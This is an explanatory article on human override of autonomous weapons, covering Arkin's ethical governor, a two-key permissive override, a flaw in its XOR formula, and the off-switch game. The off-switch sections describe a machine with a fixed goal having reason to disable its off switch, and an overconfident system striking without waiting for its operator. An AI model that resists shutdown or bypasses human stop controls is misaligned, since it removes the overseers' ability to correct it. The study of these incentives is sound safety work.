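# Human Override and Reversal of Autonomous Weapons' Actions

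## What it means to override, stop or reverse an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action after a person activates it. Armed forces have used some kinds for decades, mainly guns and interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer kinds fly over a wide area and search for targets. Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much authority a human should keep over such a weapon after activating it.

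That disagreement involves three questions. The first is whether a human may lift the limits that engineers built into the weapon's software, so that it attacks where it otherwise would not. The second is whether anyone can call off an attack once it has begun. The third is who is responsible for the attack when a commander sent the machine but the machine picked the target.

The word "override" covers two opposite commands. A stop override adds a safeguard by letting a human prevent or end an attack the machine would otherwise carry out. A permissive override removes a safeguard by letting a human make the machine carry out an attack its constraints forbid. An engineer could put both on the same console.

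### Autonomous weapons, drones and homing missiles

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons work. After someone activates the weapon, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radio signals. Software compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object it will hit, or exactly where and when. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and some quite crude devices work this way. A weapon that only navigates by itself, or only locks on to a target that someone has already picked, does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

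A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon either, because its crew chooses the target. The ICRC observes in *International humanitarian law and the use of drones in armed conflict* (2025) that armed drones of this type are now central to many military operations. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper, for example, flies it from the ground over a radio link, watches its video, picks the target and fires, though the autopilot may hold the course.

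Homing missiles are harder to tell apart from autonomous weapons, because they steer themselves towards something they sense. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, discusses two radar-seeking weapons that show the difference. The American HARM homes in on a particular radar that people identified as the target before launch, and it only refines its aim in flight. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives on it. Its users give it a search area and a library of hostile radar signals, but they don't choose a particular radar. It attacks any radar it finds whose signal matches the library, without further confirmation from a human.

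A homing missile begins to work like a Harpy if its crew fires it with settings so wide that its seeker may lock on to any member of a class within an area. A United Nations expert group dealt with such cases in September 2026. Its chair recorded that the group's working definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The definition covers a weapon if the people behind the attack have set only a category of target and the system determines which members to attack, but not if those people have themselves determined the specific group of targets, such as a particular formation they identified. On 5 September, 128 countries agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A review conference in November left open whether any future rules will be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN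 talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since a person or vehicle sets them off without anyone deciding to fire. But Sari excludes them, because a typical mine only reacts to a stimulus and does not choose between possible targets.

Most autonomous weapons in service operate under tighter limits than the Harpy. Armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and the ICRC reports that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. A supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator watches and can stop. The standard example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service with the US Navy in 1980. It searches, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input, while a human stands by to halt it. The ICRC sees these limits loosening, with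 more loitering munitions and swarms and a broader range of targets.

### The rules an attack has to meet

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, applies to whoever uses an autonomous weapon as it does to a soldier with a rifle. Its principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and so protects civilians, civilian objects and fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete military gain. The duty of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to limit civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

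Rules of engagement are a force's own orders, additional to the law, on when and against whom its members may use force. They can rule out a weapon that the force already owns. An early version of the British Brimstone missile had only one mode, in which it searched for targets by itself inside a "kill box" that the operator had marked out. The Royal Air Force found that this did not fit the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, and in 2007 it issued an urgent requirement for a version that let a human pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini's 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, takes the episode as evidence that even the armed forces that own such weapons have doubts about letting them choose targets.

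Engineers can try to write all of this into the weapon as ethical constraints, rules in its software that forbid or require the use of force. It is uncertain how much of the law such rules could capture. The ICRC points out that a soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands may look, to a sensor, much like one who is about to shoulder the rifle and shoot. A truck may carry troops in the morning and fleeing families in the afternoon. If the constraints give the wrong result in such cases, they will sometimes allow a strike that the law forbids and sometimes block one that it permits, and either error gives people a reason to want an override.

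### One attack, from activation to aftermath

An uncrewed aircraft might carry small missiles and hunt one model of enemy air-defence vehicle while a distant operator watches its video and can send it commands.

People make most of their decisions before activating the weapon. In NATO's targeting procedure, as Sari describes it, staff propose targets, check the intelligence behind them, assess whether an attack would be lawful, and keep a list of things that nobody may strike. For the aircraft in this example, they approve a category of vehicle and set the area and hours of the search. Until someone activates the weapon, they can change any of these decisions or cancel the mission.

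Lawyers disagree about how many of the legal judgments must be made before activation. The ICRC holds that an attack begins at activation, because no human has to act after that point. On this view, the user must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make while active, anywhere in its area. Sari responds that the duty to verify a target concerns the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found that object. On either view, the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues after activation.

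Later, the sensors detect a vehicle that fits the profile, and the weapon reaches the target selection stage. The software may include a governor, a component proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin that checks each proposed attack against the ethical constraints and allows or blocks it. Both kinds of override are now available. If the governor allows the strike and the operator then sees a bus pull up beside the vehicle, a stop override prevents the launch, and only the opportunity to strike is lost. If the governor instead blocks the strike because of the bus, but the commander believes the vehicle is about to shoot down a transport aircraft full of soldiers, a permissive override launches the missile anyway.

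Once the missile has left the aircraft, a stop override is an abort. A commander who then regrets a permissive override can, like anyone else, only hope that an abort will work.

The abort window runs from the missile's release to the last moment when an abort can still prevent the strike. That moment comes somewhat before impact, because the command has to reach the missile and the missile then needs time to turn away or destroy itself. The operator also needs part of the window to notice the bus and decide whether to abort. A missile that cannot receive commands has no abort window. If it has a radio link and the link fails, the outcome depends on the lost-link default, which is what engineers have programmed the missile to do when it can no longer receive commands.

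Once the missile hits, no one can override it. People can still prevent another strike, since the aircraft may have more missiles and still be searching for targets. For those the first missile hit, only repair is possible: care for the wounded, investigation, compensation and, where someone committed a crime, punishment. "Reversing" an attack can therefore mean either aborting it before it does harm or repairing the harm afterward, although repair cannot restore the lives lost.

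Other weapons go through these stages in a different order. A Harpy is launched before it has found a target, so the abort window covers both the search and the final dive, if its users have a working command link. Phalanx fires gun rounds, which nobody can call back, so a stop override has to come before the burst.

The timeline also shows that wrongly forcing an attack is usually harder to correct than wrongly stopping one. An operator who wrongly stops the hunting aircraft can often let it attack later, whereas a commander who wrongly forces a strike can undo it only during the abort window. Defensive weapons are an exception, because a sailor who wrongly halts Phalanx while a missile is closing on the ship may not be able to correct the mistake in time.

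### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack it and firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the three usual phrases. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" guided missiles. With a human on the loop, the operator can monitor the weapon and halt its attack. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself after activation.

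If the human does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not attack, but one with a human on the loop does. It therefore makes sense to treat these supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, as the U.S. Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does.

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey proposed a finer scale, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted by changing the fourth and fifth levels. The right-hand column adds the corresponding loop phrase.

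| Level | Who does what | Human's place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | In the loop |
| 2 | A program offers several targets and a human picks one | In the loop |
| 3 | A program selects the target, but cannot attack until a human approves | In the loop |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks; a human supervises and can veto or abort | On the loop |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks in line with goals that people set at planning or activation | Out of the loop |

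Amoroso and Tamburrini want levels 1 and 2 as the general rule. They would accept level 3 for targets people chose at the planning stage, or in places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas. They would reserve level 4 for purely defensive systems, such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket interceptor. They reject level 5 unless the area and time are so tightly limited that every targeting decision can still be traced to a person.

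The Dutch government has favoured a looser standard, under which commanders exercise enough control by planning the operation. This would allow the last human decision to come at activation. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that this may be enough for a target whose existence and position are known beforehand. They object when targets turn up during the mission, above all when a weapon loiters for a long time, because the conditions that justified activation may have changed by the time it strikes. The objection is strong for the Harpy but weak for a ship's gun that is active for a few minutes on an empty sea.

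None of the five levels describes a permissive override. The human at level 4 has only a veto. A commander who orders a strike that the governor has blocked has selected the target and started the attack, which is level 1, the highest degree of human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign human control three tasks: to act as a fail-safe against unlawful harm, to ensure that someone is accountable, and to leave decisions over life and death to a moral agent. A permissive override can serve accountability and moral agency while switching off a safeguard that engineers installed to prevent unlawful harm.

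## How an override of a weapon's ethical constraints works

The most detailed design for overriding a weapon's ethical constraints comes from Ronald Arkin, the Georgia Institute of Technology roboticist who proposed the governor. In 2006 he took the idea to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, his final report to the Army, described the goal as an artificial "conscience" for a lethal robot (Arkin, 2009).

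Besides the governor, the design includes a program called the responsibility advisor, which people use to authorise a mission and to overrule the governor. Arkin's team built prototypes of both in MissionLab, its simulator for robot missions.

### How the governor decides whether to fire

Arkin named the governor after the one on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine running within safe limits. The governor does not search for targets. It sits between the software that controls the weapon's behaviour and the hardware that carries out commands. When the software issues a command to release a missile, the governor passes it on, replaces it with an acceptable alternative, or blocks it.

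Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, set out the procedure. The governor works from two lists of rules. Forbidding constraints rule attacks out, and engineers derive them from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Obligating constraints require an attack, and they come only from the rules of engagement. For each proposed attack, the governor goes through these steps:

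1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks whether the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty. If they have not, the weapon holds its fire and may move to get a better look.
3. It checks every active forbidding constraint. A single one that applies is enough to block the attack.
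4. It checks the obligating constraints. At least one has to apply.
5. It searches the available weapons, firing patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If no combination is proportionate, the weapon does not fire.

In symbols, with F₁ to Fₘ for the forbidding constraints and O₁ to Oₙ for the obligating ones, the third and fourth steps together require

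NOT (F₁ OR F₂ OR … OR Fₘ) AND (O₁ OR O₂ OR … OR Oₙ).

The governor repeats the whole procedure every time the control software proposes an action, so its decision can change from one moment to the next. When it blocks an attack, it reports to the operator and the planning software which constraint was responsible. The planning software can then look for another way to carry out the mission.

The governor allows an attack only if there is an obligation to make it, so it is stricter than the law, which does not require anyone to attack a lawful target. Arkin wanted every shot to be traceable to a person's order. The governor can therefore block an attack because it breaks the law of war, because it breaks a rule of engagement (for instance, the target lies outside the kill zone), or because nobody ordered it, even if it is lawful. Overriding the governor in the first case could be a war crime,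 while in the other two it might only exceed the force's own orders.

The constraints can also be wrong. The written description of one constraint in the prototype prohibits attacks on cultural property, but the constraint's logical formula, "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark", is broader. It would block a strike on soldiers who had parked beside a museum, even if the strike would not touch the building. An operator might then have a good reason to want a permissive override.

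Some of the steps assumed abilities that machines did not have. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner acknowledged that identifying targets accurately enough was beyond the state of the art in most situations. To assess proportionality, the prototype used invented blast radii and a table that matched five levels of military necessity to tolerable levels of collateral damage. The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concluded that no known ethical governor could make the inferences needed to judge whether a response was proportionate. Arkin's article on the wider project, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), called this early work "very preliminary".

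### What the operator accepts before the mission

In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) designed the responsibility advisor so that a named person would be responsible for each use of force. They wanted people to accept responsibility when they authorise a mission or override the governor. They also assigned responsibility to whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into code.

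The operator first enters their name, military ID number and the date of their latest training, which the advisor checks against a central record. The operator then picks a mission from a list that a superior has already approved. The advisor displays the mission's obligations one at a time, in plain language, and the operator must tick a box for each. The design requires this text to explain why the attack is militarily necessary, how the weapon will recognise a combatant and how it will keep its response proportionate. The advisor shows past cases with each obligation, and the operator can consult ethicists' opinions on similar missions.

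Operators learn the forbidding constraints in training, so the advisor shows only those that have changed since then. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor loads the constraints into the governor.

This procedure clearly records who authorised what. The record is weaker evidence that the operator understood the authorisation, since people can tick boxes without reading the text beside them.

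### Two people to fire, one to stop

If the governor blocks an attack during the mission and the operator wants to go ahead, the advisor lists each constraint the attack would violate, with the reasoning behind it and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can also read the text of the underlying law. The operator must then acknowledge each violation separately, and can lift one constraint while leaving the others in force.

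A second person also has to agree. Arkin and his co-authors adapted this "two-key" rule from an American safety standard for unmanned systems. The weapon must receive two separate, validated messages in the right order from two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. Neither message may originate on the platform that launches the weapon, presumably so that a fault or an intruder on board could not send one of them.

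Once the two have agreed, the system logs the override and immediately notifies military lawyers and international authorities. It keeps monitoring the constraints and, before the weapon fires, warns the operator of any violation and requires the operator to confirm the decision again. Arkin and colleagues treat the machine from then on as an extension of the soldier, and the people who overrode it accept all responsibility for what it does.

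The lawyers learn of the override only after it has taken effect, so they cannot veto it. Arkin explained in *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, that he hoped knowing about the notice would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. Armed forces seem unlikely to agree to report their own possible crimes to an international body within seconds. Arkin said he had received little or no feedback on the project from the Defense Department.

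A stop override needs none of this. One operator can order it from the console, for any reason and without reading an explanation first. Arkin compared it to a big red button. The procedures differ because a mistaken stop is usually easier to correct than a mistaken strike. Arkin and his co-authors generally advised against using the permissive override, and thought it might be wise to leave it out of the weapon.

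The two-key rule protects well against an accidental press, a stolen password or one soldier acting alone, but less well when both people want the same unlawful thing. If the second key belongs to the operator's superior, it may not add much independent judgment, because the operator may find it hard to refuse when the superior wants to fire.

### The truth table and its flaw

Arkin and his co-authors expressed both overrides in one formula. A variable called Permission-to-Fire is either true, which enables the weapon, or false, which disables it. The governor sets it first. The operator's override is another true-or-false value, and the final setting is

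final permission = governor XOR override.

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are four possible cases.

| Governor's setting | Operator's override | Final permission | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| False (do not fire) | False (no override) | False | The weapon holds its fire |
| False (do not fire) | True (override) | True | The operator makes it fire against the governor's setting |
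| True (fire) | False (no override) | True | The weapon fires, as its orders require |
| True (fire) | True (override) | False | The operator stops it |

Every row is correct by itself, but a problem arises when the governor's setting changes while the override stays on. In this formula, "override" means "do the opposite of what the governor decides", not "stop" or "fire".

In the earlier example of the uncrewed aircraft hunting air-defence vehicles, suppose the governor allows a strike, but the operator notices a bus that the sensors have missed and presses stop. The final permission becomes false, as in the last row. A second later the sensors detect the bus too, and the governor changes its setting to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the second row now applies and the final permission becomes true. The weapon can then shoot because the override reverses the governor's new setting,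 even though the operator's command and that setting were both meant to prevent a strike.

This would also bypass the two-key rule. One person could switch the override on without a checklist or a second signature because it was only meant to stop the weapon, but it would then work as a permissive override that nobody had approved.

The opposite fault is also possible. If two people override the governor's block on firing and the bus then drives away, the governor will permit the strike. The formula then disables the weapon, even though the two people want it to fire and the governor permits it.

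Resetting the override whenever the governor changes its setting would not solve the problem. If the bus passed behind a building and the governor went back to "fire", the weapon would attack even though the operator had never withdrawn the order to stop. The error in the second row would also still occur if the operator pressed stop just after the governor had changed to "do not fire".

The text of the 2009 paper describes a safer override than its formula does. In the text, the operator can set Permission-to-Fire directly to false, and permissive overrides go through the two-key procedure. But the text does not specify how long an override stays on. An engineer could avoid the flaw by following the text, but implementing the formula with an ordinary on-off switch would build the flaw into the weapon.

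The remedy is to use two signals with fixed meanings:

final permission = (governor OR permit) AND NOT stop.

Here "stop" always means "do not fire", and it stays on until the operator withdraws it. Only the two-key procedure can switch on "permit". The next table shows the bus example under both formulas, with no permissive override in use.

| Moment | Governor | Operator's stop | Result with XOR | Result with separate signals |
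|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the vehicle is in view | Fire | Off | Fire | Fire |
| The operator sees the bus and presses stop | Fire | On | Hold | Hold |
| The sensors detect the bus as well | Do not fire | On | **Fire** | Hold |
| The sensors lose sight of the bus | Fire | On | Hold | Hold |

The permit signal needs limits. Suppose two people lift the rule about cultural landmarks to hit a vehicle beside a museum, and then an ambulance pulls up. The governor would now block the strike because of the ambulance, but a general permit would override that block too. It would be safer to switch off only the constraints that the two people have reviewed and let the governor keep applying the rest. The design already supports this, since the operator lifts constraints one by one and each constraint has a field that marks it as active or inactive. The permit should also cover a single target and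 expire after a short time. If the governor blocked the attack only because no obligation applied, lifting a prohibition would not unblock it, and the commanders would have to issue a new order.

### The two test missions

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan reported a feasibility experiment with two simulated missions. One experimenter, playing a user who did not know the system, logged on and tried to authorise each mission.

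The first mission re-created an event from 2006, when American forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the weapon had identified them correctly. The advisor told the user that the mission required firing on such groups but prohibited firing on targets near cultural property. The prohibition matched the military's decision in 2006.

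The second mission was based on video footage of an American Apache helicopter attacking three men planting a bomb. The helicopter killed two and wounded the third. The pilot then received an order to kill the wounded man, which probably violated the law of war. When a user was planning a similar mission for an uncrewed aircraft, the advisor correctly told the user about the obligations towards prisoners and the wounded.

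These tests show that the program could find the relevant rules and display them before a mission. They don't show whether the rules would change anyone's decision, because the experimenter played the part of a user. Further experiments were planned to test whether people who used the advisor would follow the law more closely than people who didn't. The advisor was described at the time as only partially implemented.

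Neither mission tested an override during an attack. A later slide presentation, *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014), lists a six-minute video demonstration of the overrides. A demonstration cannot show how often operators under pressure would use them wrongly, or how long two people would need to complete the checklist. The delay matters most when a permissive override is most justified, such as when a missile battery is about to shoot down a transport aircraft.

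The Apache case also shows a weakness in the two-key rule. In the partial radio transcript in Arkin's slides, someone who is probably the pilot reports that the man is wounded, and someone who is probably a commander immediately answers with an order to hit him. The operator and the superior who would hold the two keys therefore already agreed, and a second key alone would not have saved the man. His life would have depended on whether the warning, the checklist or the prospect of a report to lawyers made one of them reconsider, and the experiment did not measure whether these safeguards have that effect.

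It also did not test whether the weapon would detect that the man was wounded. The advisor gave its warning during planning, when it needed only the general rule. To block the second shot, the governor would have had to detect that a legitimate target had just become a protected person. Arkin's slides still listed this as an open research question five years later.

### What later projects kept

The 2018 survey *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* notes that researchers generally credit Arkin's group with first implementing ethical reasoning in a machine. Most later work has taken up the governor but left out the override.

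Arkin reviewed some projects that used the governor or similar constraints in a 2017 collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. His laboratory adapted the governor for a small humanoid robot that watches a patient with Parkinson's disease and their caregiver, and steps in if their relationship starts to go wrong. The laboratory took the robot's rules for this from occupational therapy manuals. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School used similar constraints to keep uncrewed undersea vehicles out of forbidden areas during a search. Arkin mentions no counterpart to the two-key override in any of these projects. He thought that use in battle was probably "a decade or two away".

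Other researchers tried to prove that such a system would obey its rules. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a robot that must keep a human from falling into a hole. The researchers used model checking, in which a computer examines every situation that a mathematical model allows. They proved that the robot would choose an action it expected to end in a fall only if it expected every other action to end the same way. Such a proof covers the robot's choices but not its predictions, which may be wrong. An engineer could use the same method to check that no sequence of events turns a stop into permission for a weapon to fire. The check would expose the XOR flaw quickly, because the failure needs only two steps.

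Arkin's newest work moves from blocking attacks to grading weapons before anyone deploys them. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes running a weapon through many simulated variants of a mission and scoring it. A zero means the proposed use is illegal, and a one means it meets the minimum a military lawyer would accept. The paper's example reuses a scenario from 2009, in which an enemy convoy sits between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. In the original demonstration, the governor found a bomb release point that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

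The US military's research agency, DARPA, funds this work through its ASIMOV programme. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* describes the aim as a common language for testing how ethically difficult a situation is and how well an autonomous system performs in it. The programme develops benchmarks, not autonomous systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted*. It may therefore help decide which weapons are fit for use, but it will not supply a working governor or override.

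### Whether the design works with learned models

Arkin's override depends on constraints that people wrote and can read, so the advisor can display, explain and switch off each one. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) criticised this design because the governor cannot learn and relies entirely on people to adjust it, but that limitation is useful for an override. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan deliberately kept neural networks and similar methods out of the ethical components. They allowed one component to revise the constraints in response to experience, but only between missions and only if the operator was told about each change.

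By 2026 many autonomous systems relied on models that learn from data and that people cannot read as a list of rules. Whether Arkin's design still works depends on which part of the weapon the learned model replaces.

If only the control software is replaced, the governor can stay as it is, because it checks each proposed attack regardless of how the control software arrived at it. Researchers still build systems on this principle. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) translates social, legal and ethical rules into a formal model, which a separate enforcement program applies while the system runs. People can easily modify the rules. In *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Blycha, Myint and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents in general, including autonomous weapons. Legal instruments outside the agent, which could include a military mission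 plan, would govern each of its acts, and a "legal kill switch" would revoke its authority. They say the remaining work includes a formal specification and empirical tests.

A blocked strike is harder to explain when a learned model identifies the targets. The rule "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark" is still readable, but a neural network decides whether each condition is met. The advisor can still show which rule blocked the strike, but not necessarily why the network mistook a warehouse for a mosque. Commanders who want to override the governor may often accept the rule but dispute whether its conditions are met. Arkin's checklist would help them little, since it mainly explains the law. The Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) reports that lawyers and engineers at a 2025 West Point symposium discussed uncertainty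 in AI-based targeting at length.

The design fits worst if a learned model also replaces the constraints. Language models do refuse many unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports a test of eight models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, on 322 prompts that invited violations of the law of war, such as requests for advice on attacking civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98 per cent. Some cited the relevant law, while others refused curtly. The paper describes these refusals as encouraging but fragile. The prompts were also openly unlawful, whereas in the cases of the wounded man and the crowded cemetery the difficulty is recognising what is there. The models tested are old as of late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

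Even a model that always refused correctly would be hard to override in the way Arkin intended. Training does not give it a separate rule about cultural landmarks that two officers could inspect and switch off. The officers could instruct the model to ignore its objection, or replace it with a model that has weaker objections, but either might remove more restraint than they meant to. The model could generate an explanation of its refusal, but that explanation might not reflect the actual cause. A stop override avoids these problems if engineers wire it to the weapon's release mechanism, because it then works regardless of what the model does.

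## Whether a human should be able to lift the constraints

The arguments for letting a person stop an autonomous weapon do not automatically support letting a person make it fire. Overriding a weapon's refusal to fire helps only if the refusal was wrong, and otherwise causes the harm that engineers wrote the constraint to prevent.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made a mathematical case for the stop override in AI systems in general. A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is switched off. They used a simple game between a human and a robot to look for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

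The robot is considering an action. U stands for the action's value to the human compared with doing nothing, and it is negative if the action would do more harm than good. The designers built the robot to benefit the human, but it does not know U and can only assign probabilities to the possible values. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
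- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the human is perfectly rational, which here means that they allow the action whenever U is positive and stop it whenever U is negative. Waiting then yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones. That is max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0, and its average is E[max(U, 0)]. Without the human, the robot has to make a single choice that covers all the cases, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is always at least as good:

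E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The proof is that max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, whatever U turns out to be, so its average is at least as large as both 0 and the average of U. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly better.

In an invented example, the software on the uncrewed aircraft that hunts air-defence vehicles gives a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle is standing alone and a 10 per cent chance that a bus is beside it. A strike is worth +10 in the first case and −50 in the second. Striking at once is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Waiting for a perfect operator, who stops only the strikes that would hit the bus, is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the stop override adds 5.

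All of that gain comes from the operator's knowledge. If a faulty radio stopped half of all strikes at random, waiting would be worth only 2, less than striking at once.

### When the operator makes mistakes

Real operators miss some bad strikes and stop some good ones. With the same invented numbers, stopping a bad strike saves 50 and stopping a good one loses 10.

| Operator | Bad strikes the operator stops | Good strikes the operator stops | Value of waiting | Value of striking at once |
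|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 9 | 4 |
| Fairly reliable | 70% | 20% | 5.7 | 4 |
| Overloaded | 40% | 50% | 1.5 | 4 |

The fairly reliable operator still improves the result, while the overloaded one makes it worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge how well it is driving.

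They also derived a general condition. They assumed that the human makes errors at random but seldom makes large ones, and that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human reverses what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is the benefit of a human who responds to the stakes, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss from interruptions unrelated to the stakes, like those from the faulty radio. Waiting is worthwhile only if the first term is larger.

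Suppose the aircraft's sensors have missed the bus, so its software puts the chance of a bus at 1 per cent. By its calculation, striking at once is worth 9.4, and waiting for the fairly reliable operator is worth only about 7.8. A machine that chose whether to wait would therefore strike without waiting for the operator, precisely when the operator has seen something its sensors missed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also notes that a robot has less incentive to accept a shutdown if its estimate of what the human wants is too certain and it correctly models the human as irrational.

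Making the machine less confident only partly solves the problem. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted produced less value for its user, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. A weapon is safer if its software does not decide whether to obey. Engineers can instead test the stop override with real operators before deployment to find out whether it does more good than harm.

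The game also leaves out several features of war. Waiting does no harm in the game, but when a ship is under missile attack, a few seconds' delay may do more harm than the operator's judgment would prevent. The game has no enemy who might send a false stop command. And U measures what is good for the human holding the switch, who may not care about the people on the bus. Such an operator would let bad strikes through, so the stop override would neither protect the passengers nor put them in more danger. A permissive override would put them in more danger, because it would give the operator a new way to kill them.

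In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) expected that keeping a human in the decision loop would soon slow robots down badly in battle. They thought it might also make the assessment of risk worse, because a robot near the target could judge the danger better than an operator thousands of miles away. But even a machine that is better than its operator on average can gain from a stop override, if the operator catches some of its errors without stopping many good strikes. With the numbers in the table, the operator must be nearly twice as likely to stop a bad strike as a good one. This is fairly easy for an operator with a clear view and enough time, but much harder for one who has neither.

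### The case for a permissive override

The simplest argument for a permissive override is that the governor will sometimes block a lawful and important strike. A constraint may be too broad, like the one that protected soldiers parked beside a museum, or the sensor readings may be wrong.

The commander may also have information that the machine lacks. A governor might block a strike on a building that its map lists as a school, although the commander knows that the pupils left months ago and the enemy now launches rockets from the roof. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar argument for letting a human stop a machine. Even a robot with an exact description of what its user wanted could take a disastrous action if it lacked one fact that the user had.

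A third argument is that armed forces work because their members follow legitimate orders, and a weapon that can block a commander's order without appeal seems to reverse the chain of command. The commander planned the operation, may have more information about the battle than one weapon has, and must answer for losses if the strike does not happen.

The final argument is about emergencies. Arkin and colleagues based their permissive override on the philosopher Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), in which they found four attitudes that people take to the law of war:

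1. People ignore the law when breaking it seems to produce better results.
2. People let the law erode, because their cause seems so urgent that the enemy's rights count for less and less.
3. People keep the law whatever the consequences.
4. People override the law, but only in the face of an "imminent catastrophe".

Arkin and his co-authors wanted the machine always to keep the law, and only humans to be able to override it in a catastrophe. They distrusted the idea, considered by the social scientist Perri 6 in 2001, that a machine might set aside its own rules in an emergency. Walzer thinks the victims' rights are not cancelled by an emergency but are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden", so the soldier or statesman who overrides them has to bear the guilt. A machine cannot bear guilt, which is one reason to require a named person to make that decision.

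Walzer's standard is too narrow to justify an override button on every weapon. His best-known example is Britain's bombing of German cities, which he thought defensible while Britain faced Nazi Germany alone with no other effective means of attack, but not after that danger had passed. A government in such a position has time to order its engineers to change the software, and it has other weapons. An operator is more likely to want the override to save the transport aircraft full of soldiers, but losing the aircraft would not be a catastrophe on Walzer's scale. If saving the soldiers justified the risk to the bus, the strike may have been proportionate and lawful without an exception. The operator would then be correcting the weapon's mistaken refusal and would not need Walzer's argument.

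The switch would also work the same way for people with any of the four attitudes. Officers whose respect for the law has eroded are likely to believe they are facing an emergency.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers have a duty to refuse some orders. Arkin and colleagues cite a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet under which members of the armed forces must obey only lawful orders. They conclude that an autonomous weapon should also refuse unethical orders.

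Lin and colleagues count this as a substantial reason to use robots at all. In their view, a properly programmed robot would refuse an immoral order, whereas armies train human soldiers to follow every order. This conflicts with the pamphlet, but the pamphlet states a rule, while Lin and colleagues describe how training affects people. The Apache crew ordered to shoot a wounded man had the same rule to rely on.

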